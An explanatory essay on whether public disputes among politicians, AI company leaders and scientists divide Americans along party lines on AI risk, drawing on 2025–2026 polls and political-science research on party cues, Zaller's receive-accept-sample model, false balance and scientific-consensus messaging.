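# How public disagreement among elites shapes public and partisan views on AI risk

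## The question and how a party divide is measured

Politicians, the heads of AI companies and scientists publicly disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and what governments should do about it. AI risk covers all the serious harms they argue over, from job losses and criminal misuse to the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. In September 2026, leaders of AI companies asked for slower development, and US President Donald Trump, a Republican, refused. The question is whether such disputes divide the public along party lines. The feared precedent is climate change, on which the views of American Democrats and Republicans moved far apart.

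Polls on AI can seem to show either that the parties agree or that they are divided. AP-NORC (2026), a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC institute, interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. As in most American polls, each party's figure includes independents who lean toward it. These results could pass for agreement, since a majority of each party gave the same answer, but they also show a difference of 22 percentage points.

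### Elites, cues and frames

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from political science. An *elite* is a person or body whose stated views reach a wide public. Examples include a senator and an AI company's chief executive who gives television interviews about human extinction.

A *cue* is information about who holds a position, which people use to form their own view. If someone who has never thought about licensing AI models hears that the head of an AI company favors it, that is a cue, whether it makes licensing look wise or suspicious. A *party cue* tells people that a party or its leader supports or opposes something. Trump gave one in September 2026 when, as EconoTimes noted in *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote on his social network that AI needed only a "strong and smart" president as a guardrail. An *expert cue* tells people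 what scientists or other specialists believe, such as a headline saying that a group of computer scientists takes extinction from AI seriously. Company leaders are hard to classify because they know the technology but also sell it, so people may disagree about whether they are speaking from expertise or self-interest.

A *frame* is a way of describing an issue that makes one consideration stand out. Unlike a party cue, it doesn't need a named speaker. A pollster who asks about slowing AI down and mentions the danger of falling behind China has framed the choice as a race. Framing can matter a good deal. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Political speech usually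 combines frames with party cues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described Trump's objection to a slowdown as a concern that China would gain an advantage. If a Republican hears this and changes her mind, it is hard to know whether the cue from Trump or the frame about China caused the change.

The *partisan gap* is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. *Polarization* is growth in the distance between the parties' supporters over time. The 22-point gap alone is not polarization, but a rise to 22 from 10 points a year earlier on the same question would be.

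Public conflict among elites can draw attention to AI risk without changing how far apart the parties are. A quarrel between a president and several chief executives is news, and it may lead people who had never considered AI risk to start thinking about it. Attention has plenty of room to grow. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their two top issues. If a public dispute doubled that 6% among both Democrats and Republicans, more voters would see AI as a top issue, but the issue would be no more partisan than before.

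Disagreement can also make people unsure. Someone who hears one eminent scientist call extinction a real prospect and another dismiss it may conclude that nobody knows. Polls would then show more "not sure" answers in both parties. A party split appears only if Democrats and Republicans draw different lessons from the same argument, for instance because each group believes the speaker it already trusted. One dispute may have all of these effects at once on different people, so a change in the total number who worry about AI does not show which effects occurred.

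### What the polls ask about

Pollsters ask about at least five different attitudes, and news reports often run them together as "views on AI".

General concern is a feeling about AI as a whole. Pew Research Center, in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, measured it in June 2025 by asking whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited. Belief in catastrophic risk is a judgment about what could happen. The radio station WIOD, in *Poll* (2023), reported a YouGov survey on whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 that measured support for regulation by asking whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

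The remaining two attitudes are trust in those who would regulate AI and approval of a leader's handling of it. To measure trust, Pew Research Center asked in March 2025 whether Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026, measured approval.

| Attitude | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
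|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 | Pew Research Center |
| Belief in catastrophic risk | AI could threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 | WIOD |
| Support for regulation | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | +24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Trust in regulators | Trust the US to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | −18 | Pew Research Center |
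| Approval of a leader | Approve of Trump on AI policy | 4% | 40% | −36 | *Trump and AI* |

The surveys differ in date and method, so the table is only a rough guide. It does show that majorities of both parties can agree even when the gap between them is large. The gap on regulation is larger than the gap on trust, yet most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that the government had done too little. On trust, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, while 56% of Democrats did not.

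Questions about trust and approval can split the parties like this because people can answer them without having any opinion about AI. How far people trust the government depends partly on who is running it, and how they rate Trump's AI policy depends partly on what they think of Trump. The clearest evidence is a reversal reported in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. In 2024, when the Democrat Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. It is unlikely that the parties had swapped views on how AI should be regulated in the meantime. The March 2025 survey also supports this explanation, because the party pattern reversed when Pew asked about the European Union,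 which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted to regulate AI.

Concern, belief in catastrophe and support for regulation need not split by party in this way, because the usual questions name no politician and so give a Republican no hint of what a Republican ought to say. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, although the same respondents were 36 points apart by party on Trump's AI policy. Answers to a question about extinction could also come to split by party if party leaders attached themselves firmly enough to one answer.

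Even the approval figures look less partisan than is usual for such questions. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The center suggests that AI may be too new for people to have learned where each party stands.

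Question wording also changes the results within each kind of attitude. A May 2026 Fox News poll found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favored putting the public interest first in AI regulation. In the same poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Both questions are about regulation, but the second also involves an older disagreement about America's role in the world.

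Questions about extinction need particular care because people can be concerned about a disaster they think improbable. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, while only 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely. Both results can be right. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* objected that "how concerned are you" leaves it unclear whether people should allow for how probable they think the outcome is.

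Some figures that look like partisan gaps measure something else. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This growing ideological gap does not convert directly into a gap between Democrats and Republicans, because many Americans call themselves moderates. Another YouGov survey found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that wording covers nuclear weapons as well as AI.

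### The arithmetic of a gap

Write D for the percentage of Democrats who give an answer and R for the percentage of Republicans. Then

gap = D − R

polarization = later gap − earlier gap

The second line works as long as the same party is ahead both times. If the parties have changed places, the signed result is misleading. In Pew's figures on confidence in the government, the gap went from 54 − 70 = −16 to 74 − 61 = +13. Subtraction gives a change of 29 points, but the distance between the parties shrank slightly, from 16 points to 13. In such cases, we have to compare the sizes of the gaps without their signs. Pew's companion question, on confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, is a better candidate for polarization. The share with little or no confidence went from 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans to 65% and 53%, so the gap grew from 1 point to 12.

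Each of these percentages comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. If chance in picking respondents were the only source of error, 95 out of 100 samples would give a result within that margin of the true figure. The gap between the parties has a larger margin than either party's figure because it combines the errors of two samples. A change in the gap has an even larger margin because it combines the errors of four.

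Take an invented pair of polls, a year apart, each with 700 Democrats and 700 Republicans. In the first, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans want AI companies to need a license. In the second it is 55% and 46%. The gap has gone from 4 points to 9. For answers near 50%, the margins are:

- one party's figure: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 700) = 0.037, or 3.7 points
- the gap in one poll: √(3.7² + 3.7²) = 5.2 points
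- the change in the gap: √(5.2² + 5.2²) = 7.4 points

The first gap, 4 points with a margin of error of 5, may not be real. The second, 9 points with the same margin, probably is. The measured gap grew by 5 points during the year, but the margin of error on that change is about 7, so there may have been no real change. To bring that margin down to 5 points, the pollster would need a little over 1,500 people from each party in both polls. A shift of a few points between two ordinary polls is therefore very weak evidence of polarization, though several shifts in the same direction on the same question are stronger evidence.

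Real margins are usually wider than this formula gives, because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, which reduces precision. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll included 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans. The simple formula would give a margin of 4.8 points for the gap between them, but the margins AP-NORC published, 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, give 6.4. The 22-point gap on the speed of AI development is well above that margin. A change in the gap between two polls of this kind would have to exceed about 9 points to be outside the margin of error.

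Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same regulation question in June and July. The share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 22. With two separate samples of that size and weighting, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be roughly 10 points. The actual margin is smaller because 1,241 people answered both times, and comparing people with themselves removes some of the noise. Even so, a 2-point change is no sign that the parties were converging. Opinion can also move a long way without polarizing. Over the same months, opposition to having new data centers (the buildings that house AI computers) nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

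A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error, and comparisons between pollsters bring in other differences. According to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said around June 1, 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in late September. The two polls cannot show how much of that difference is a real change of opinion, because their questions were worded differently and about 12% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three speeds offered, against about 1% of AP-NORC's.

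Even a large and growing gap between the parties does not show that elites caused it. Democrats and Republicans already differ in other ways that are relevant to AI, such as how much they want government to regulate business, and politicians often adopt positions their voters already hold. To separate these explanations, researchers need experiments that show a party cue to a random subset of people, or polls taken just before and just after a leader speaks, which are weaker evidence.

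## How a party leader's position moves voters

The political scientist John Zaller gave the most influential account of how politicians' positions become voters' opinions in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people receive a message, accept or resist it, and sample from what they remember when someone asks for their opinion. Political scientists call this the receive-accept-sample model.

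### Receiving, accepting and sampling

A person receives a message only if they come across it and understand it. Suppose a group of senators proposes requiring companies to get a federal license before training the largest AI models. Someone who follows politics closely will probably hear about the plan within days, while someone who skips the news may never do so. Zaller called this difference political awareness and measured it mainly with factual questions about politics, since people who know the answers have evidently been paying attention.

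People then accept or resist the message. In Zaller's model, they seldom judge an argument on its merits. They resist it when it clashes with their predispositions, the lasting loyalties and values they bring to politics, such as attachment to a party or distrust of government. But they have to notice the clash, which requires what *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, calls "contextual information". A Republican who knows that the licensing plan comes from Democrats has a reason to be wary of it, while one who doesn't know may think it sounds sensible. Inattentive people often lack this information, so although they are less likely to hear a message, they are more likely to accept it when they do.

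Sampling happens when a person answers a survey question. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most survey answers do not reflect anything like a true attitude. People hold a mix of half-remembered considerations for and against a policy, and they answer from the ones that come to mind at that moment. Recent news and earlier survey questions make some considerations more likely to come to mind. The same person can therefore give different answers in March and June without having changed her mind in any deep sense.

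The first two steps make up the core formula:

probability of change = probability of reception × probability of acceptance given reception

People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive a political message. They are less likely than others to accept it only when it conflicts with their predispositions, because they are better at spotting the conflict. Whether they change their views more or less than others therefore depends on who sends the message.

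### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 20% of people with low attention receive a given message about the licensing plan, as do 50% of those with medium attention and 90% of those with high attention.

Suppose first that the leaders of both parties support licensing and nobody prominent opposes it. Neither Democrats nor Republicans have a partisan reason to resist the message, so assume that 60% of those who receive it accept it, whatever their level of attention. To predict poll results, assume also that everyone who accepts the message says they favor licensing, and that everyone else has no basis for an answer and is equally likely to say they favor or oppose it.

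| Attention | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Change | Favor licensing, both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 12% | 56% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| High | 90% | 60% | 54% | 77% |

When elites agree, the most attentive people change their views the most, and Democrats and Republicans move in the same direction. Zaller (1992) called this the mainstream effect in a book chapter, *The mainstream and polarization effects*. His example was President Richard Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in 1971, which commentators across the political spectrum praised. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while Democratic activists, who had mostly favored controls already, hardly moved. The public as a whole became about 10 points more favorable over the following weeks. The case is not a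 pure test of elite agreement, because Nixon was the Republicans' leader and loyalty to him probably accounts for some of the 45-point jump.

Now suppose that Democratic leaders support licensing, Republican leaders oppose it, and both messages are equally loud. Zaller (1991) extended the model to two opposing messages in *Information, Values, and Opinion*. People accept their own party's message as readily as before. They are less likely to accept the other party's message if they recognize its source, and people who pay more attention recognize it more often. Assume, then, that the acceptance rate for the other party's message is 50% at low attention, 40% at medium and 20% at high. Anyone who accepts both messages, or neither, has an even chance of taking either side.

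| Attention | Receive each message | Accept own party's | Accept other party's | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 50% | 51% | 49% | 2 |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 40% | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| High | 90% | 60% | 20% | 68% | 32% | 36 |

Among highly attentive Democrats, 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% accept the message in favor and 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% accept the one against. With the coin tosses, the share in favor is 50% plus half the difference, or 68%. The figures are reversed for Republicans, so 32% of the highly attentive are in favor. The most attentive people divide most by party because nearly all of them hear their own side's message and they reject most of what they hear from the other side. If half the supporters of each party pay little attention, 30% pay some and 20% pay a lot, the gap between the parties is about 11 points in the whole public,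 and the most attentive fifth accounts for 7 of them.

Multiplying reception by acceptance for the other party's message alone gives 10%, 20% and 18%. The other party is therefore most likely to persuade people in the middle, who pay enough attention to hear its case but not enough to reliably recognize whose it is.

Real data show the same fan shape. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, plotted the views of registered voters in 2008 on eight issues, including taxes, the Iraq war and handguns, and found Democrats and Republicans furthest apart among the best informed. Zaller doubted that well-informed people reason their way to their party's positions, because the positions they hold together have so little to do with one another, but he conceded that a single survey cannot rule this out. In the best-informed quarter, for example, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on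 the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who did not want the taxes.

A test in Canada supported only part of Zaller's model. The 1988 Canadian election centered on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and the two main opposition parties opposed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used a survey of 3,609 voters, about 80 of them interviewed on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception worked as Zaller had said, with 65% of the most aware third knowing where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. Acceptance did not, because among people who had received the messages, predispositions shaped opinion about as strongly for the least aware as for the most aware. Among voters who leaned against the agreement, the estimated probability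 of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 points for the most aware.

Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a hotly contested campaign, anyone who gets the message can connect it to their own values. Zaller's defenders can reply that his model already covers this, because attention matters less when a message is loud and familiar. Dobrzynska and Blais reasonably answer that nobody has settled how loud or familiar a message must be, which makes it too easy to explain away the model's failures afterwards. The model's claim that attentive people divide first is safest on issues that most people can still ignore, as most voters in Jain's poll could with AI in mid-2026.

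### A shortcut or a loyalty?

Zaller's model describes who follows party leaders, but it allows two explanations of why they do. Voters may follow leaders to save time, since someone who broadly shares a party's aims can adopt its position instead of studying every bill. On this view, leaders' positions matter because people know little, and they should matter less once people have the facts. Alternatively, people may belong to a party as they belong to a church or support a team, and taking its side is part of belonging. In that case, facts should make little difference, and strong partisans who know a lot about politics should follow as readily as anyone.

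Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) is the classic evidence that people follow their party out of loyalty. Cohen asked liberal and conservative university students to judge generous and harsh welfare programs. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous programs and conservatives preferred the harsh ones. When Cohen added which party backed each program, liberals supported a harsh program if Democrats did, and conservatives supported a generous one if Republicans did. The program's contents lost nearly all their influence. The students had the details in front of them, so they did not need the party label as a shortcut. They also denied that the party had influenced them. However, the programs were invented, so the students had nothing to lose by following their party.

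John Bullock found a different result in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). He gave adults newspaper-style articles about changes to a state health care program, varying both what the changes would do and which party's legislators supported them. Unlike most earlier researchers, he described the policy at length. Party cues had an effect, but the content of the policy affected people at least as much, and sometimes much more. Party cues may therefore seem powerful in other experiments partly because participants are told little else.

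Whether information changes people's opinions may also depend on how divided the parties are. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, ran experiments on oil drilling and on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They gave participants arguments for and against, some strong and some weak. Some participants were told nothing about the parties, some that the parties took different sides but were not far apart, and others that the parties were far apart and internally united. The first two groups tended to side with the stronger argument. Those told that the parties were polarized sided with their own party even when its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in the opinions they reached that way.

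That finding suggests that once parties take firm positions on an issue, evidence no longer changes people's minds. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They showed 4,531 Americans some of 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, and sometimes also told them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, held the opposite view. The leaders' positions changed people's views, often more than the messages did. But the messages were about as persuasive when people knew their leader disagreed as when they weren't told his position.

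Tappin and his colleagues found that the effects of an argument and a party leader's position roughly add together. Suppose an argument for licensing raises support among Republicans by 4 points and Trump's opposition lowers it by 10. Support would fall by 6 points in a group that gets both, instead of the 10 it would have fallen without the argument, but a pollster who saw only the drop could miss the argument's effect. Druckman and his colleagues thought instead that party conflict changes how people judge the arguments themselves. The two studies differ in design, since telling people that whole parties disagree is not the same as giving them one leader's view. But Tappin's later study deserves more weight on the narrower question of whether a leader can make voters ignore evidence, because it covered 24 issues instead of two.

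This evidence does not settle whether voters follow a leader as a shortcut or out of loyalty, and most people probably do some of both. Voters who treat a leader's endorsement as evidence and weigh it alongside the arguments behave much as the shortcut explanation suggests. Cohen's students, who ignored what they had just read, fit the loyalty explanation better.

### Following Trump, and recoiling from opponents

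Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on many of the same issues, which makes him unusually useful to researchers. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked people about a set of policies. They truthfully told some that Trump had taken the liberal side and others that he had taken the conservative side. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he had taken, including many who called themselves strong conservatives. This suggests that these conservatives weren't using Trump as a guide to conservative principles, because then his liberal statements should have made them suspicious.

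Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, tested whether people follow a party leader less readily on issues they care about. Before the November 2018 election, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the election, they asked the same people for their positions and randomly varied whether each question mentioned a liberal Trump position, a conservative one or none. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, don't know as 0 and opposition as −1. A liberal cue from Trump moved the average toward the liberal side by 0.32 among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, and by 0.22 among those who cared very much. A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 people switching from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it.

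Caring about an issue weakened Trump's influence by about a third when he went against his party's usual ideology, but strengthened it when he took the conservative side. In the second case, Republicans who cared very much moved 0.18 toward the conservative position, while those who did not care at all moved only 0.06, which could be due to chance. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weak for people who did not care at all, because people called only 3% of the issues put to them "not at all important". The estimates for that group therefore have wide margins of error, and for both kinds of cue they overlap with the estimates for people who cared very much.

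If the pattern holds for AI, Republicans who come to care more about the subject might follow Trump more closely when he opposes regulation, because opposing new rules on business is a familiar conservative position. They might follow him less closely if he came out for strict federal licensing. It isn't clear, however, that voters yet think of either position on AI as the conservative one.

Barber and Pope could not say whether their respondents were following Trump himself or the Republican Party, since everyone knows which party he leads. An experiment by the news outlet Politico and the pollster Public First partly separated the two. Newsmax (2025) reported that the pollsters surveyed 2,051 American adults online between October 18 and 21, 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical bills that listed only measurable effects, such as a change in monthly taxes, and who supported or opposed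 each bill. The pollsters limited the descriptions this way so that they could calculate how large a tax change would offset an endorsement.

The typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump backed, but $27 if only Republican lawmakers backed it. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would pay $61 for a bill that Democrats backed, but would support one that Trump backed only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. They would also give up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state to avoid siding with him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

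Trump voters would pay $65 for a bill Trump endorsed, and the comparable figure for Harris voters is $61. Newsmax concluded that Republicans would pay almost twice as much as Democrats for their side's policies, but it seems to have compared the $65 with the $33 that Harris voters would give up to avoid a bill Trump endorsed. Trump's endorsement was worth more than twice as much to his voters as another Republican's. The dollar amounts come from people choosing between imaginary bills about which they knew almost nothing else, so they are probably a poor guide to what anyone would actually pay.

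Harris voters moved toward their own party's position nearly twice as much as they moved away from Trump's. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson found the reverse during the 2008 presidential campaign. He told some people that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy. A candidate's endorsement did not raise support for the policy within his own party, but it lowered support in the other party. An endorsement by President George W. Bush had the same effect. Naming a politician also divided people more than naming a party.

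The difference may be because Nicholson asked about real policies in the middle of a campaign. Many Democrats may already have assumed that Obama supported a policy they liked, so they learned nothing from hearing that he did. The Politico bills were blank, so respondents had no basis for such an assumption. Whatever the reason, a leader can widen the partisan gap without persuading any supporters if his endorsement puts opponents off. When one party's leader takes up AI safety, or dismisses it, the other party's voters may change their views more than the leader's own voters do.

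### Which issues leave room for other voices

Most experiments on cues test one issue at a time, and Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, suspected that this is why the experiments' results conflict. They ran nine similarly designed experiments on foreign policy topics, among them climate change, military force, China's growing power and the role of international institutions. In each one, people read a basic description of the issue, and some also read a view that many experts share. The experts were described as Republicans, as Democrats or without any mention of party.

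The researchers expected the outcome to depend on how many people did not already agree with the experts and how far apart the parties already were. On issues where many people disagreed with the experts or had no view, and the parties were close together, every version of the message worked. Both Republicans and Democrats moved toward the experts' view, even when the experts belonged to the other party. On issues where the parties were already far apart, people resisted experts with no party label but responded to partisan ones, which pushed the parties further apart.

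Even a cue from highly trusted experts can appear to fail if nearly everyone already agrees with them, because few people are left to persuade.

These results suggest that people will listen to unaffiliated experts on AI questions where the parties are still close, such as general concern, but will stop if those questions become partisan. However, the experiments compared different issues at about the same time and did not follow one issue as it became partisan. Climate change differs from international institutions, for example, in many ways besides how divided the parties are over it.

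### From experiments to real politics

In an experiment, the researcher shows everyone the cue, which puts the probability of what Zaller calls reception close to 100% and leaves only acceptance to measure. Outside experiments, reception can be much lower. If a leader's statement would change the minds of 20% of the people who hear it, but only 30% of people hear it, it changes the minds of 6% of people overall. But a real leader can repeat a statement for months, while most experiments deliver the cue once.

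For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard interviewed the same Danes in five waves, during which parties suddenly reversed their positions on two welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement. Supporters of those parties changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted what they had said before. Because the interviews followed the same people, the shift can't come from people joining or leaving the party's base. The parties also gave speeches and arguments for their reversals, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a party's reasons from the effect of its name. It does show that voters' opinions can change quickly in response to a party on an issue that affects their own incomes.

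Voters also influence leaders. Twenty years after his book, Zaller wrote that he had overstated the power of elites, because leaders often choose positions that they expect the public to want. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls at the time did not show such a strong commitment to preventing it. He acted on that belief, and Zaller thought he may well have been right. Zaller also no longer believed that science-minded experts supply the parties with their new positions. He now gave that role mainly to interest groups and activists, who work within the parties to commit officeholders to their causes.

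Opinions that come from leaders may also be shallow. Zaller credited the political scientist Gabriel Lenz with perhaps the strongest proof that presidents and presidential candidates can change their supporters' minds on major issues. But Lenz also found that people give these opinions little weight when they vote. A partisan gap on AI in the polls might therefore have little effect on elections.

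### When the leader's own party objects

So far each party has been united, but on AI a president may face objections from members of his own party in Congress. A 2020 national survey experiment in the journal *Political Communication* tested that situation separately for Republicans and Democrats. Respondents read news-style reports about an invented bill, some of which said that a leader of their party supported it. The leader was Trump for Republicans and Obama for Democrats, and each was departing from his party's usual position. Both situations had real precedents. Trump had been more willing than House Republicans to spend money on infrastructure, and Obama had promoted a trade deal that many Democrats in Congress disliked. Some respondents also read that their party's members in Congress opposed the bill. Others read detailed information that gave good reasons to oppose it.

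When members of their own party in Congress objected, Republicans followed Trump just as much, while Democrats followed Obama less, but still to a sizable degree. Barber and Pope cite the experiment as evidence that conflict within a party weakens cues, but only the results for Democrats support this. The critical information did little to reduce either leader's influence. Conservative Republicans who read it without hearing from Trump did become less favorable to the bill, so people had not simply ignored it.

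This result fits the Politico experiment, in which Trump's name was worth $65 a month to his voters and Republican lawmakers' names were worth $27. Both suggest that if Trump and Republicans in Congress disagree about AI, most of the Republican voters who take a cue from either will take it from him. But the experiment tested a single report of objections from Congress, and months of campaigning by governors or popular conservative broadcasters might have a larger effect. Trump's voters also have to know his position. Many Republicans in *Trump and AI* were not sure whether they approved of his AI policy, and some had probably not received a clear message from him.

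## What people conclude when experts contradict each other

When two computer scientists disagree about AI, voters usually don't already have a side, the way most do when party leaders disagree. Few people feel loyal to a school of machine learning, so most have no partisan reason to accept one scientist's view and resist the other's. They may end up unsure, or they may go with the scientist they trust more.

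How people react to expert disagreement depends partly on how they learn of it. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on disputes such as whether aluminum is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People found experts less credible when half asserted a link and half denied it than when all agreed that the link was uncertain. But the evidence is mixed. In one study, readers trusted scientists more when the scientists admitted the uncertainty themselves than when other experts raised it, while in another, doubts from outside researchers increased trust.

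People may also consider what a speaker knows and stands to gain. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* cites earlier research suggesting that a scientist's claim loses less credibility when the person disputing it is not an expert or has a vested interest. On AI, suspicion of company self-interest can make people doubt either side, because playing down the danger helps sell the product and playing it up makes the product sound powerful.

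Experts' political leanings also affect how credible they seem. In one online experiment, people rated invented academics whose social media posts showed different political views. Neutral academics seemed most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more partisan in either direction, especially among people on the opposite side. A dispute among AI experts could therefore become partisan if the worried experts came to look like Democrats and the unworried ones like Republicans, or the reverse.

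### When a few experts dissent

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even a small skeptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for action. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that people assume scientists almost all agree until they hear otherwise, so a stronger consensus won't increase public support unless skeptics almost stop speaking out.

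The experiment is good evidence that dissent lowers support, but weaker evidence about what people assume beforehand. Participants who heard nothing may not have wondered whether scientists agreed. On climate change, at least, people do not assume that nearly all scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in six European countries in which estimates of the scientific consensus ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland, while the true figure is at least 97%. Years of hearing from skeptics may have lowered these estimates, but the surveys cannot show that.

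News reports often quote one expert from each side, even when very few experts are on one side. Critics call this false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether it misleads people who also know the true numbers. He first showed participants how many film critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and asked them to estimate the film's overall score on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. The excerpts made participants slightly worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that critics disagreed about. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which ensured they read it.

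Koehler then showed 402 people the views of a panel of leading economists on one of four questions. The panel largely agreed on two of the questions. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Everyone saw the percentages, and some people also read one comment from each side.

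On the questions where economists agreed, the two comments made people think there was much less agreement, even though the percentages were on the same screen. People were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the questions where economists were split, the comments made little difference.

Koehler suggests several reasons. People may not take into account that the dissenter was chosen because he dissents. Two opposing quotations may make the question look evenly balanced, or the disagreement itself may make people feel generally uncertain. Koehler did not test which of these explanations applied, and he avoided subjects on which people have strong views.

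Journalists can reduce the problem by stating clearly where most experts stand. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasizing the expert consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers. But the comments misled Koehler's participants even though they had exact percentages, so such statements probably reduce the distortion without removing it.

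### Telling people that scientists agree

If apparent disagreement creates doubt, telling people that scientists agree should reduce that doubt. Većkalov and colleagues tested this with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, while a control group read an unrelated message. The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

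The message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would put the typical reader above 52% to 54% of the control group. The effect on worry was 0.05 and could be due to chance, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (pooled results from many experiments) that also found a large effect on perceived consensus and a small one on attitudes.

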